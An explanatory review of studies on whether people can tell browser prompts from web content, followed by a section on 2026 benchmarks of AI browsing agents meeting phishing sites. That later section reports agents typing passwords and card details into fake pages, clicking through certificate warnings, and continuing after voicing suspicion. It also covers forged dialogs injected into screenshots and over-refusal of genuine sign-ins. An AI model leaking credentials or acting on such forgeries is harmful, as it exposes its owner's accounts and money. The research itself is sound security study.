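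People identified the source of password and payment prompts so often partly because the scoring accepted two answers for them. Accuracy averaged about 70% on the computer and 75% on the phone for elements with two accepted answers, compared with 50% and 44% for the others. Someone could also choose "Google Password Manager" for a password prompt just because the words matched. When shown the offer to save a password, only 27% of computer users named Chrome as the source, while 55% named the password manager, which was also counted as correct.

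Picking at random among the named parties would have scored about 23%, so respondents' higher scores show that they knew something. But answering "Google Chrome" every time would have scored 87% on the computer and 80% on the phone, because Chrome had drawn most of the elements. Respondents did not know this, but the comparison shows that the overall score depends heavily on which elements the researchers chose.

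A better test of whether people can tell a website from a browser is to compare how often they named the website for elements it had drawn and for elements it had not. On the computer, 71% named the website as the source of its own search box, while an average of about 19% named it as the source of elements it had not drawn. People could often tell the website from the browser, but far from reliably.

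The address bar is the most worrying item in the table, because advice to trust it over the page depends on people knowing that the page did not draw it. Among computer users, 78% said they were very or extremely familiar with the address bar, but only 57% knew that it belonged to Chrome. On phones, 23% of users thought the website had made it.

### Naming whoever is asking

When a site requests a user's location, Chrome displays a prompt to allow or block the request. Half of the computer users thought bestbuy.com had drawn this prompt, and a third thought Chrome had. When Chrome itself needed the phone's location, Android displayed its own prompt, which 59% of people thought Chrome had drawn.

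In both cases, people most often named the party that wanted the information, although the program displaying the prompt was there to keep that party in check. They may have thought of the requester as "responsible" for the prompt despite the instructions. This explanation fits the overall results, in which elements that included the website's name but no personal details scored about 20 percentage points lower than elements with neither. Most of the elements with only the name were permission requests, though, so the name itself may not have caused the errors.

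### Familiarity, logos and personal details

People who said they were very or extremely familiar with an element were right more often, by 14 percentage points on the computer and 15 on the phone. After adjusting for the elements' other features, Harbach and Johnson found that familiarity roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). They describe this as making people twice as likely to be right, but doubling the odds raises a 50% chance only to 67%. However, 79% of phone users were familiar with an older version of Chrome's location prompt, and only 26% knew where it came from.

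Elements with a Chrome logo, a Google logo or an illustration in Google's style scored 13 to 34 points higher than those without. On the phone, five of the seven elements with such a cue were password or card prompts, for which two answers counted as correct, so the scoring probably exaggerates the effect there.

Chrome can display a small window that lets people sign in to a website with an account from another company. Researchers showed some people a version for Google accounts and others a version for Apple accounts, each with that company's logo. Chrome had drawn both. On a computer, 69% of people who saw the Google version correctly named Chrome as the program that drew it, compared with 37% of those who saw the Apple version. On a phone, the figures were 67% and 33%.

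The logo clearly influenced people, but it showed whose account they would be using, not which program had drawn the window. Anyone who answered "Google Chrome" because they saw Google's logo was right by coincidence, and would just as readily attribute a forgery with the same logo to Google.

Personal details such as an email address made no significant difference, although they ought to be better evidence because an unfamiliar website usually does not have them. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes a slight improvement, and Chromium's guidance for designers lists account names among the cues that matter.

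Whether the element appeared in response to a user's action also made no consistent difference. On the phone, elements that did scored 12 points higher, but on the computer the adjusted effect was small and in the opposite direction.

### A border that pages cannot cross

Browser designers make important prompts overlap the address bar because a web page cannot draw there. In a 2022 blog post, Stark argued that the boundary between the page and the browser's own interface, known as the "line of death", is too subtle for most people. According to Harbach and Johnson, Stark also argued in the post that the line fails with modern websites and browser designs.

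Their survey tested this on the computer by showing different people Chrome's location prompt in different positions, with about 204 people for each:

| Position of the prompt | Named Chrome | Named the website |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping the address bar by a few pixels | 33% | 50% |
| Overlapping more of the browser, with the bookmarks bar visible | 29% | 46% |
| A few pixels lower, with no overlap | 25% | 55% |
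| In the middle of the page | 36% | 33% |
| In the middle of the page, with the rest dimmed | 37% | 43% |

None of the differences in correct answers was statistically significant, though the samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Correct answers fell by 8 points when the prompt was moved down so that it no longer overlapped, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of 17. But people answered correctly at least as often with the two prompts in the middle of the page, where any website could have drawn them, as with the ones that crossed the line.

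The finding that position has "minimal impact" is well supported for location prompts on a computer, but much less so for phones. Across all the phone elements, those that overlapped the address bar scored 8 to 10 points higher than the rest, and their adjusted odds of a correct answer were two to three times as high. Position may not have been the reason, though, because only seven phone elements overlapped the address bar, and these included the address bar itself and the bright red malware warning.

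The line between the browser's interface and the web page can carry reliable information even if hardly anyone uses it. A page cannot draw a prompt that really crosses the line, so someone who knows this rule can tell that such a prompt did not come from the website. People who don't know the rule just see a box near the top of the window. Making the prompt overlap the interface more would not help them much because, as *The Line of Death* points out, nothing in the browser explains what the overlap means.

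People are also unlikely to work out the rule for themselves, because genuine elements often break it. Eighteen of the 25 phone elements did not overlap the address bar, and Chrome had drawn most of those, so a prompt that stays below the address bar may be genuine or fake.

text/plain's *Security Surfaces* (2025) gives an example from the desktop. When someone points at a link, Chrome displays the link's destination in a small bubble at the bottom left of the window. The bubble is genuine, but it sits where a page can draw an imitation, and a page can also change the destination at the moment of the click. Lawrence, who wrote the post, therefore does not count it as a *security surface*, a part of the interface that presents information people rely on to make a security decision. Chromium published a list of Chrome's security surfaces years ago, but according to Lawrence, "Approximately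 no one has ever seen it."

Chromium still tells designers to put trustworthy elements above the line between the browser's interface and the page, or to make them overlap it, though it acknowledges that users do not understand the concept well. Keeping the rule is reasonable because it makes some forgeries imperfect and gives knowledgeable people something to check, but designers cannot count on it to protect everyone else.

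### A "Security & privacy" label on Android

If people do not use a prompt's position to tell where it comes from, a label might show them. The second survey tested such a label on 3,057 people in the United States, Britain and India, none of whom worked in the technology industry. Participants imagined opening a shopping app for the first time and saw a request to use the phone's microphone.

Android users saw one of three versions. The first was the standard prompt. The second added a shield and the words "Security & privacy" at the bottom. The third also had the sentence "Your device is showing you this permission request" above the picture of the prompt. iPhone users saw only Apple's standard prompt.

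| Correct answers | Standard | Label | Label and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who put the prompt on the screen? (Samsung) | 62% | 61% | 64% |
| Who put the prompt on the screen? (other Android) | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Where would you change your choice later? (Samsung) | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Where would you change your choice later? (other Android) | 64% | 66% | 75% |

The label alone did not significantly improve the answers to either question. If the researchers divided the other Android users evenly between the versions, the label is unlikely to have raised the share who knew the prompt's source by more than about 5 percentage points.

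Although the sentence stated the answer to the first question, 43% of the other Android users still got the question wrong. They may not have read the sentence, or they may have thought that the app "put" the prompt on the screen by asking for the microphone, which is true in a sense. When asked separately who wanted to use the microphone, 75% to 80% of people in every group correctly named the app. So most people understood the request better than they understood who was displaying the prompt.

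The sentence did help the other Android users find the right settings, but they were choosing between the app's settings and the phone's, and its opening words, "Your device", may simply have pointed them towards the phone. iPhone users did about as well without any help: 77% chose the phone's settings and 62% named the source of the prompt.

The surveys do not establish Harbach and Johnson's suggestion that permission prompts from a phone's operating system are easier to attribute than Chrome's. In the second survey, "Android" and "My device" both counted as correct, so someone picking at random from those two and "The app" would have been right 67% of the time. In the first survey, which scored answers more strictly, Android's own prompt had the lowest score.

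The researchers thought the label might have failed because it was unfamiliar and people saw it only once. A label that people had learned to recognise over several years might work better, but it would be easy to copy, so people who had learned to trust it could be easier to deceive.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong decision

Neither survey measured whether people who misjudge the source of a prompt make worse decisions. The respondents looked at still images, with no task of their own and no real attack. In real use, they could have learned something from the steps leading up to a prompt, but they might also have only glanced at it. Harbach and Johnson leave both the effect on behaviour and people's response to forgeries to later research.

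The studies suggest how confusion about genuine prompts could cause harm. Someone who believes that a microphone prompt comes from the app, merely as a courtesy, may doubt that refusing will make any difference, whereas someone who knows that it comes from the phone can expect the phone to enforce a refusal.

Websites already exploit the confusion over permission prompts. If a person clicks "Block" on Chrome's real prompt, the site cannot ask again. *The Line of Death* explains that some sites therefore show a fake prompt first, which they can repeat as often as they like, and trigger the real one only after the person clicks "Allow" on the fake. The fake grants nothing by itself, so Chromium considers it less dangerous than a page that covers part of a real prompt and changes the name of the site asking. A fake password prompt is more dangerous because the attacker gets the password as soon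 as the person types it.

Chromium advises designers to send people to the browser's settings for some choices instead of inventing new kinds of prompt, so that people have fewer kinds to learn. Harbach and Johnson propose studying tools that would let people inspect where an element came from, or a vibration that accompanies genuine prompts. They mainly recommend relying less on people recognising trusted prompts and more on technical protections that work in the background.

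## AI agents given the same cues, 2026

Some people now leave part of their browsing to AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to a browser or a whole computer. Software repeatedly gives the model the current page and carries out the action it chooses, such as clicking or typing. An agent that pays bills or handles email may hold its owner's passwords, so it has to judge which pages should get them, using some of the same signs that browsers show to people.

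### What an agent receives

The mistakes an agent can make depend on what information its software gives it. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave their agents the displayed address, the words on the page and the form fields, all as text. The browser agent in *OpenForgeRL* (2026) received a picture of the page, plus the address and title as text.

Agents that get the address as text have an advantage over the people in the earlier experiments. They receive it at every step, two v's are different characters from a w in any font, and a page cannot change the browser's address by drawing an address bar. An agent can still fail to use the address (the closest equivalent to a failure to look), misread its structure (a failure to understand), or recognise that it is wrong and continue anyway (a decision to proceed).

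Other agents receive only a picture of the page. In *LabOSBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate simulated laboratory instruments, the agent works from its instructions and a screenshot of the simulator's page. On a phishing site, an agent like this would have no address bar to check, which would be the fault of its software. It would also be easier to fool than a person with a picture-in-picture attack, because the fake address bar would be the only one in the screenshot.

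The software in *Anchor* (2026) takes a picture of the whole display, including the browser window. An agent that works from such pictures could, like a person, overlook the address, misread the double v or accept a window drawn inside the page. It also couldn't detect by sight a forgery that matches the real screen exactly, but it could use the same tests people can, such as dragging the window.

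An agent can heed a warning only if its browser shows one. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, sent eight popular agents to a test page on Google's list of phishing sites, and six of them showed no warning. The other two, both made by Anthropic, showed the warning built into the underlying browser. The six therefore had no warning to act on, unlike Chrome's users in 2013, most of whom turned back when warned.

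Certificate warnings worked better. When a page had a self-signed certificate, six of the agents refused to visit it, asked the user what to do or never loaded it. Of the other two, Director showed no warning and visited the page, while Browser Use got the warning and clicked through it to finish its task.

### Seven models and eight kinds of fake

Ahmed and colleagues invented 15 services, including banks, shops and government offices, and gave each an official address, a sign-in page and made-up account details. Each fake page had one of eight faults, such as a misspelled address or a certificate warning. The researchers matched every fake page with a genuine one for the same service, keeping the request and instructions the same. They counted a leak only when an agent submitted account details to a fake page, regardless of what the agent said it had done.

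In the main test, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. In the second test, the agent had the details of all the accounts and was asked to sort an inbox. One email, either fake or genuine, called for a sign-in that the user had not mentioned.

| Model | Leaks when asked to sign in | Genuine sign-ins not done | Leaks when sorting the inbox | Genuine sign-ins not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
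| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

When asked directly, every model signed in to most of the genuine pages and a substantial share of the fake ones. The two worst performers, Qwen and Llama, are small models that anyone can download and run.

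When sorting the inbox, the agents leaked less but also left many genuine sign-ins undone. Ahmed and colleagues call these false refusals, which is harsh. The user had asked the agent to sort the email, and an assistant could sensibly decline to log in to a bank in response to a message, even if the message turned out to be real. The false refusals in the first test are more clearly failures, because there the user had asked for the sign-in.

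None of the seven models tested is among the strongest available in late 2026. The benchmark did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so its results don't show how often those models would leak.

### Which fakes the agents caught

The main test included 32 cases of each kind of fake. The table shows in how many of them five of the models leaked:

| What was wrong | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
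|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official domain, but no encryption | 28 | 29 | 30 | 28 | 27 |
| Wrong ending (.invalid for .example) | 11 | 14 | 16 | 13 | 24 |
| Page and address named different services | 5 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 19 |
| Service's name placed under an unrelated domain | 3 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Number in place of a name | 2 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 19 |
| One-letter misspelling | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
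| Look-alike character | 0 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| Certificate warning | 0 | 3 | 18 | 18 | 20 |

The Claude models did well on addresses with misspellings or look-alike characters, the kind of trick that fooled nearly everyone shown bankofthevvest.com. This is consistent with the models receiving the address as text.

GPT-5-mini's results are odd. It leaked in exactly 12 of 32 cases for five very different faults, from a bare number to a single swapped character. The design of the benchmark suggests why. In half of the cases, the agent did not have the service's official domain. In three quarters, the user had not asked it to check the address. If GPT-5-mini signed in whenever both were true and never otherwise, it would leak in

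32 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 12

cases of each kind. The model's other averages roughly fit this rule too. So the quality of the disguise seems to have made no difference to it. It checked the address when it had the means or the instruction to do so, and otherwise treated the user's link as good.

Some fake addresses had the right name but the wrong ending. One was kestrel-credit.invalid, while the genuine page was at kestrel-credit.example. Because the service was invented, no model could have learned its address in training, and nothing in the two names shows which is right. An agent without the official domain therefore had almost no way to identify the fake, even though it could read every character. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 14 of these cases but in only three with misspellings, which a reader can often spot without knowing the correct address. Agents may do better with real banks, whose addresses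 they have probably seen many times.

### The official domain without encryption

Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 9.4% of the 32 cases with a certificate warning and in 90.6% of the 32 cases with the official domain and no encryption. With so few cases, both figures are uncertain by 10 points or more, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The matching genuine pages allow a more direct test of whether the agents took any notice of the missing encryption. The first two columns below compare pages at the same address, one beginning with "https" and the other with "http":

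| Model | Signed in: genuine page | Signed in: no encryption | Signed in: certificate warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 88% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 91% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 88% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 91% | 88% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 84% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 81% | 81% |

Removing the encryption made almost no difference to most of the models' behavior. All 63 bank customers in the 2007 study also carried on, but some of them probably never looked at the address bar, whereas the agents received "http" as text.

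The agents may not have understood what the missing "s" in "http://" meant. The benchmark did not test this, but such ignorance seems unlikely in the larger models, which can usually explain HTTPS well when asked.

Obedience may also have contributed, since the user had supplied the address, "http" included, and asked the agent to sign in there. But it does not explain why the agent accepted this fault but not others. The user supplied the misspelled addresses in the same way, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused nearly all of those.

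The best explanation is that the models gave the missing encryption very little weight. A certificate warning describes the danger explicitly, whereas "http" is a passive sign that the reader has to interpret and treat as a reason to stop. One result from the inbox test suggests that a model can use this sign: Sonnet 5 signed in to 36% of the genuine pages but only one of the 16 unencrypted ones. No user had told it to sign in, so the missing encryption may have been enough to change its decision. Sixteen cases are too few to be confident of that, and the other models showed no such caution.

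The researchers' instructions also partly explain the leaks. In some cases, the researchers told the agent to compare the page's domain with the official one and to stop if the two did not match exactly, but did not mention encryption. An unencrypted page at the official domain passes this check. Such pages made up 12.5% of the fakes, so an agent that followed the instruction perfectly would leak on 12.5% of the fakes, which is exactly the rate for Sonnet 5. Ahmed and colleagues write that agents "match only the hostname string and ignore the transport", but the domain was the only thing this instruction told them to check.

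Whether these cases count as phishing is debatable, and "exposing a password" would be a better description. The benchmark defines any unencrypted page as an unauthorised recipient. This has some justification, since anyone on the network could read the password, and a bank whose sign-in page suddenly lost its encryption might well be under attack. But the page was at the service's own address, and the benchmark did not simulate anyone intercepting the connection.

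An agent in a real browser would also meet this situation less often. Ukani and colleagues gave their eight agents an unencrypted link to a site that also supported HTTPS. Seven switched to the encrypted version and ChatGPT Agent blocked the connection, in each case before the model had to decide anything.

Leaving out the unencrypted cases lowers the leak rate from 20% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 31% to 23% for Opus 4.8, but only from 77% to 76% for Llama. All seven models still gave passwords to impostors.

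### Giving the agent the official domain

The instruction to compare domains came with the official domain to compare against. This reduced leaks for every model, and most of them completed more of the genuine sign-ins as well:

| Model | Leaks: no help | Leaks: domain and instruction | Genuine sign-ins not done: no help | Genuine sign-ins not done: domain and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
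| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 54.7% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 71.9% | 5.2% | 15.6% |

The test changed two things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the domain and how much from the instruction. General advice to act safely, without the domain, did little. GPT-5-mini still leaked in 70.3% of cases, and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more than with no advice.

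The user's request to sign in only if the site was genuine had a bigger effect. It cut GPT-5-mini's leaks from 59.9% to 9.4%, but raised the share of genuine sign-ins the agent failed to complete from zero to 46.9%. That is close to the half of cases in which the agent did not have the official domain. If those were the cases in which it declined to sign in, it was doing what the user wanted, since it could not confirm that the site was genuine.

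A capable model has less trouble comparing two addresses than many of the people in the domain-highlighting studies had, but unlike a password manager, it doesn't do so automatically. The benchmark's "vault policy" was an instruction to release data to official domains, with nothing to enforce it. In the inbox test, GPT-5-mini leaked data in 15.6% of cases with this policy and 19.8% without any help.

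A person who distrusts an email from their bank can ignore the link and go to the bank's usual address. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether agents would do this when the email was fake but the account did need attention. The best model, GPT-5-mini, signed in safely at the genuine site in 27.7% of cases. It did so more often when the account record gave the full sign-in address (38.1%) than when it had to find the domain in an old email (17.3%). Opus 4.8 never reached the genuine site, but it never leaked anything. In 722 of 768 cases, it flagged the request instead of acting on it, which many users would probably prefer.

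### Agents that voice suspicion and continue

For *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026), researchers built 91 scam sites and gave four models a made-up person's details, including a social security number, a payment card and a password. Without privacy guidance, agents disclosed such critical details in 54.5% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate, and 93.1% with Gemini 3 Flash, the highest.

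The researchers then tried three kinds of guidance. A one-line privacy reminder lowered the average from 72.7% to 62.4%, a phishing checklist lowered it to 51.9%, and an instruction to stop and consider the site's safety before submitting anything lowered it to 49.4%. Even with that last instruction, agents disclosed critical details in 35.9% of the sessions where they had called the site suspicious.

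In people, this would be a decision to proceed, like that of the shoppers who understood a phishing warning and continued. Some of the agents gave reasons for continuing, for example that the form was labeled secure. But Llama 4 Scout wrote the remark in the paper's title after it had already submitted a social security number and card details, and an agent cannot have overruled a suspicion that it formed only after submitting.

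Roy and colleagues also ran the agents on ten genuine sites that asked for the same information, and report no leaks. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it sounds, because they count a leak when data reaches an attacker, and a genuine site has no attacker.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 363 websites rebuilt from reported scams. Each site displayed some evidence of fraud before the agent could pay or submit anything. The agents received a picture of the page, its address and a text list of its contents. The share of scams they fell for ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In 45% of the runs in which an agent was deceived, it had first mentioned a specific risk. One agent questioned a rental deposit payable to a private owner, then paid it, although the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent.

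When these agents gave a reason for continuing despite a concern, they usually cited the user's request. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay any unexpected fee below it. Others, given similar requests, stopped because the user had not agreed to the site's terms. The agents' explanations may not be the real causes of their behavior, but they suggest that obedience mattered more here than in the unencrypted cases.

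Wu and colleagues also asked the same models directly whether each site was a scam, and the models recognised 97% of the scams. During ordinary tasks, they stopped and reported a problem in only 75% of runs. This resembles the difference between primed studies and staged attacks on people. When asked, the models recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them, but while doing another task they did not always recognise the fraud or act on it. Adding a one-sentence warning to the task that some websites may be scams lowered the deception rate by 24 percentage points for the three models given it. It also lowered the completion of genuine tasks by three percentage points. Software can add the warning to every task, though a person who saw it that often would soon get used to it.

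The agents' decisions depended little on the address. Hiding it raised the deception rate by two points, and 3.2% of the agents' successful warnings relied on the address alone. Some participants in Dhamija and colleagues' experiment similarly judged sites by their content, but this was more reasonable for the agents, because the sites they saw always contained visible evidence of fraud.

This may also explain a large difference between the benchmarks' results. The *ScamWorld* agents went ahead with only 2% of scams that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet, whereas every model in CredLeakBench leaked credentials at least ten times as often when the user asked it to sign in. Both benchmarks tested GPT-5.6 Luna. In CredLeakBench, the page usually looked normal and only the address was wrong. Agents seem better at noticing a suspicious page than a suspicious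 address, although the tasks, instructions and most of the models also differed.

Earlier tests found agents easy to manipulate. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted tricks that work on people, such as false urgency, promised rewards and forged identities, and tested them on five agent systems running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The tricks worked 67.5% of the time on average, and forging a trusted identity worked more than 80% of the time. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tricked agents into signing in when their task did not require it, succeeding 86% of the time on average.

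Urgency may affect agents less than it affects people. Roy and colleagues compared matching sites with and without urgent language and found no clear effect. In CredLeakBench, most models leaked credentials less often when the user was in a hurry than when the request was neutral. Llama was an exception, leaking them 87.5% of the time with a hurried user and 76.6% with a neutral request.

### Fake dialogs in a screenshot

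All of these agents had the address as text or could read the page's contents. An agent that works only from screenshots is in a situation more like that of the people who accepted fake browser windows and password prompts.

In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted forged system messages into the screenshots that agents received during ordinary tasks. On desktop computers, nine models chose to click the forged control in an average of 64% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 75% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 43%. The researchers counted these choices but did not carry out the clicks.

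Some of the original instructions encouraged agents to deal with dialogs on their own. With neutral instructions, which also told agents to treat on-screen content as evidence, not orders, the desktop average fell only to 59%. Llama-3.2-11B's rate was the lowest with the original instructions, at 14%, but rose to 36% with the neutral ones. A model that tries to click the button but misses also counts as having resisted, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that the model recognised the forgery.

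The larger problem is that the benchmark has no matching genuine dialogs to compare with the forged ones. An agent that clicks on every dialog would get the same score as one that examined the forgery and found it convincing. Runs without any attack showed that the models could usually do the tasks, but didn't test whether they could tell a real system message from a fake.

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, came closer to a paired design. They created ordinary desktop tasks and added a hazard to some, such as a fake dialog or an imitation of an official website. On the imitation sites, the agent could still finish the task safely by typing the official address into the address bar. They used these tasks to train an agent that sees only screenshots, but measured its safety on a different benchmark, so they have no separate result for fake dialogs or websites.

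*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes an attack that rearranges genuine pieces of the screen to produce a screenshot indistinguishable from a real one. The change happens inside the agent's own compromised software, after the browser has drawn the page. The paper shows that a model can be unable to detect a false screenshot, but it does not test what a malicious website could do.

None of these experiments compares how an agent responds to genuine and forged windows that look exactly the same, in otherwise identical tasks. Researchers would need to count how often the agent typed a password into each. Any difference would have to come from something other than the windows' appearance, such as the address supplied as text or a test the agent ran on the window.
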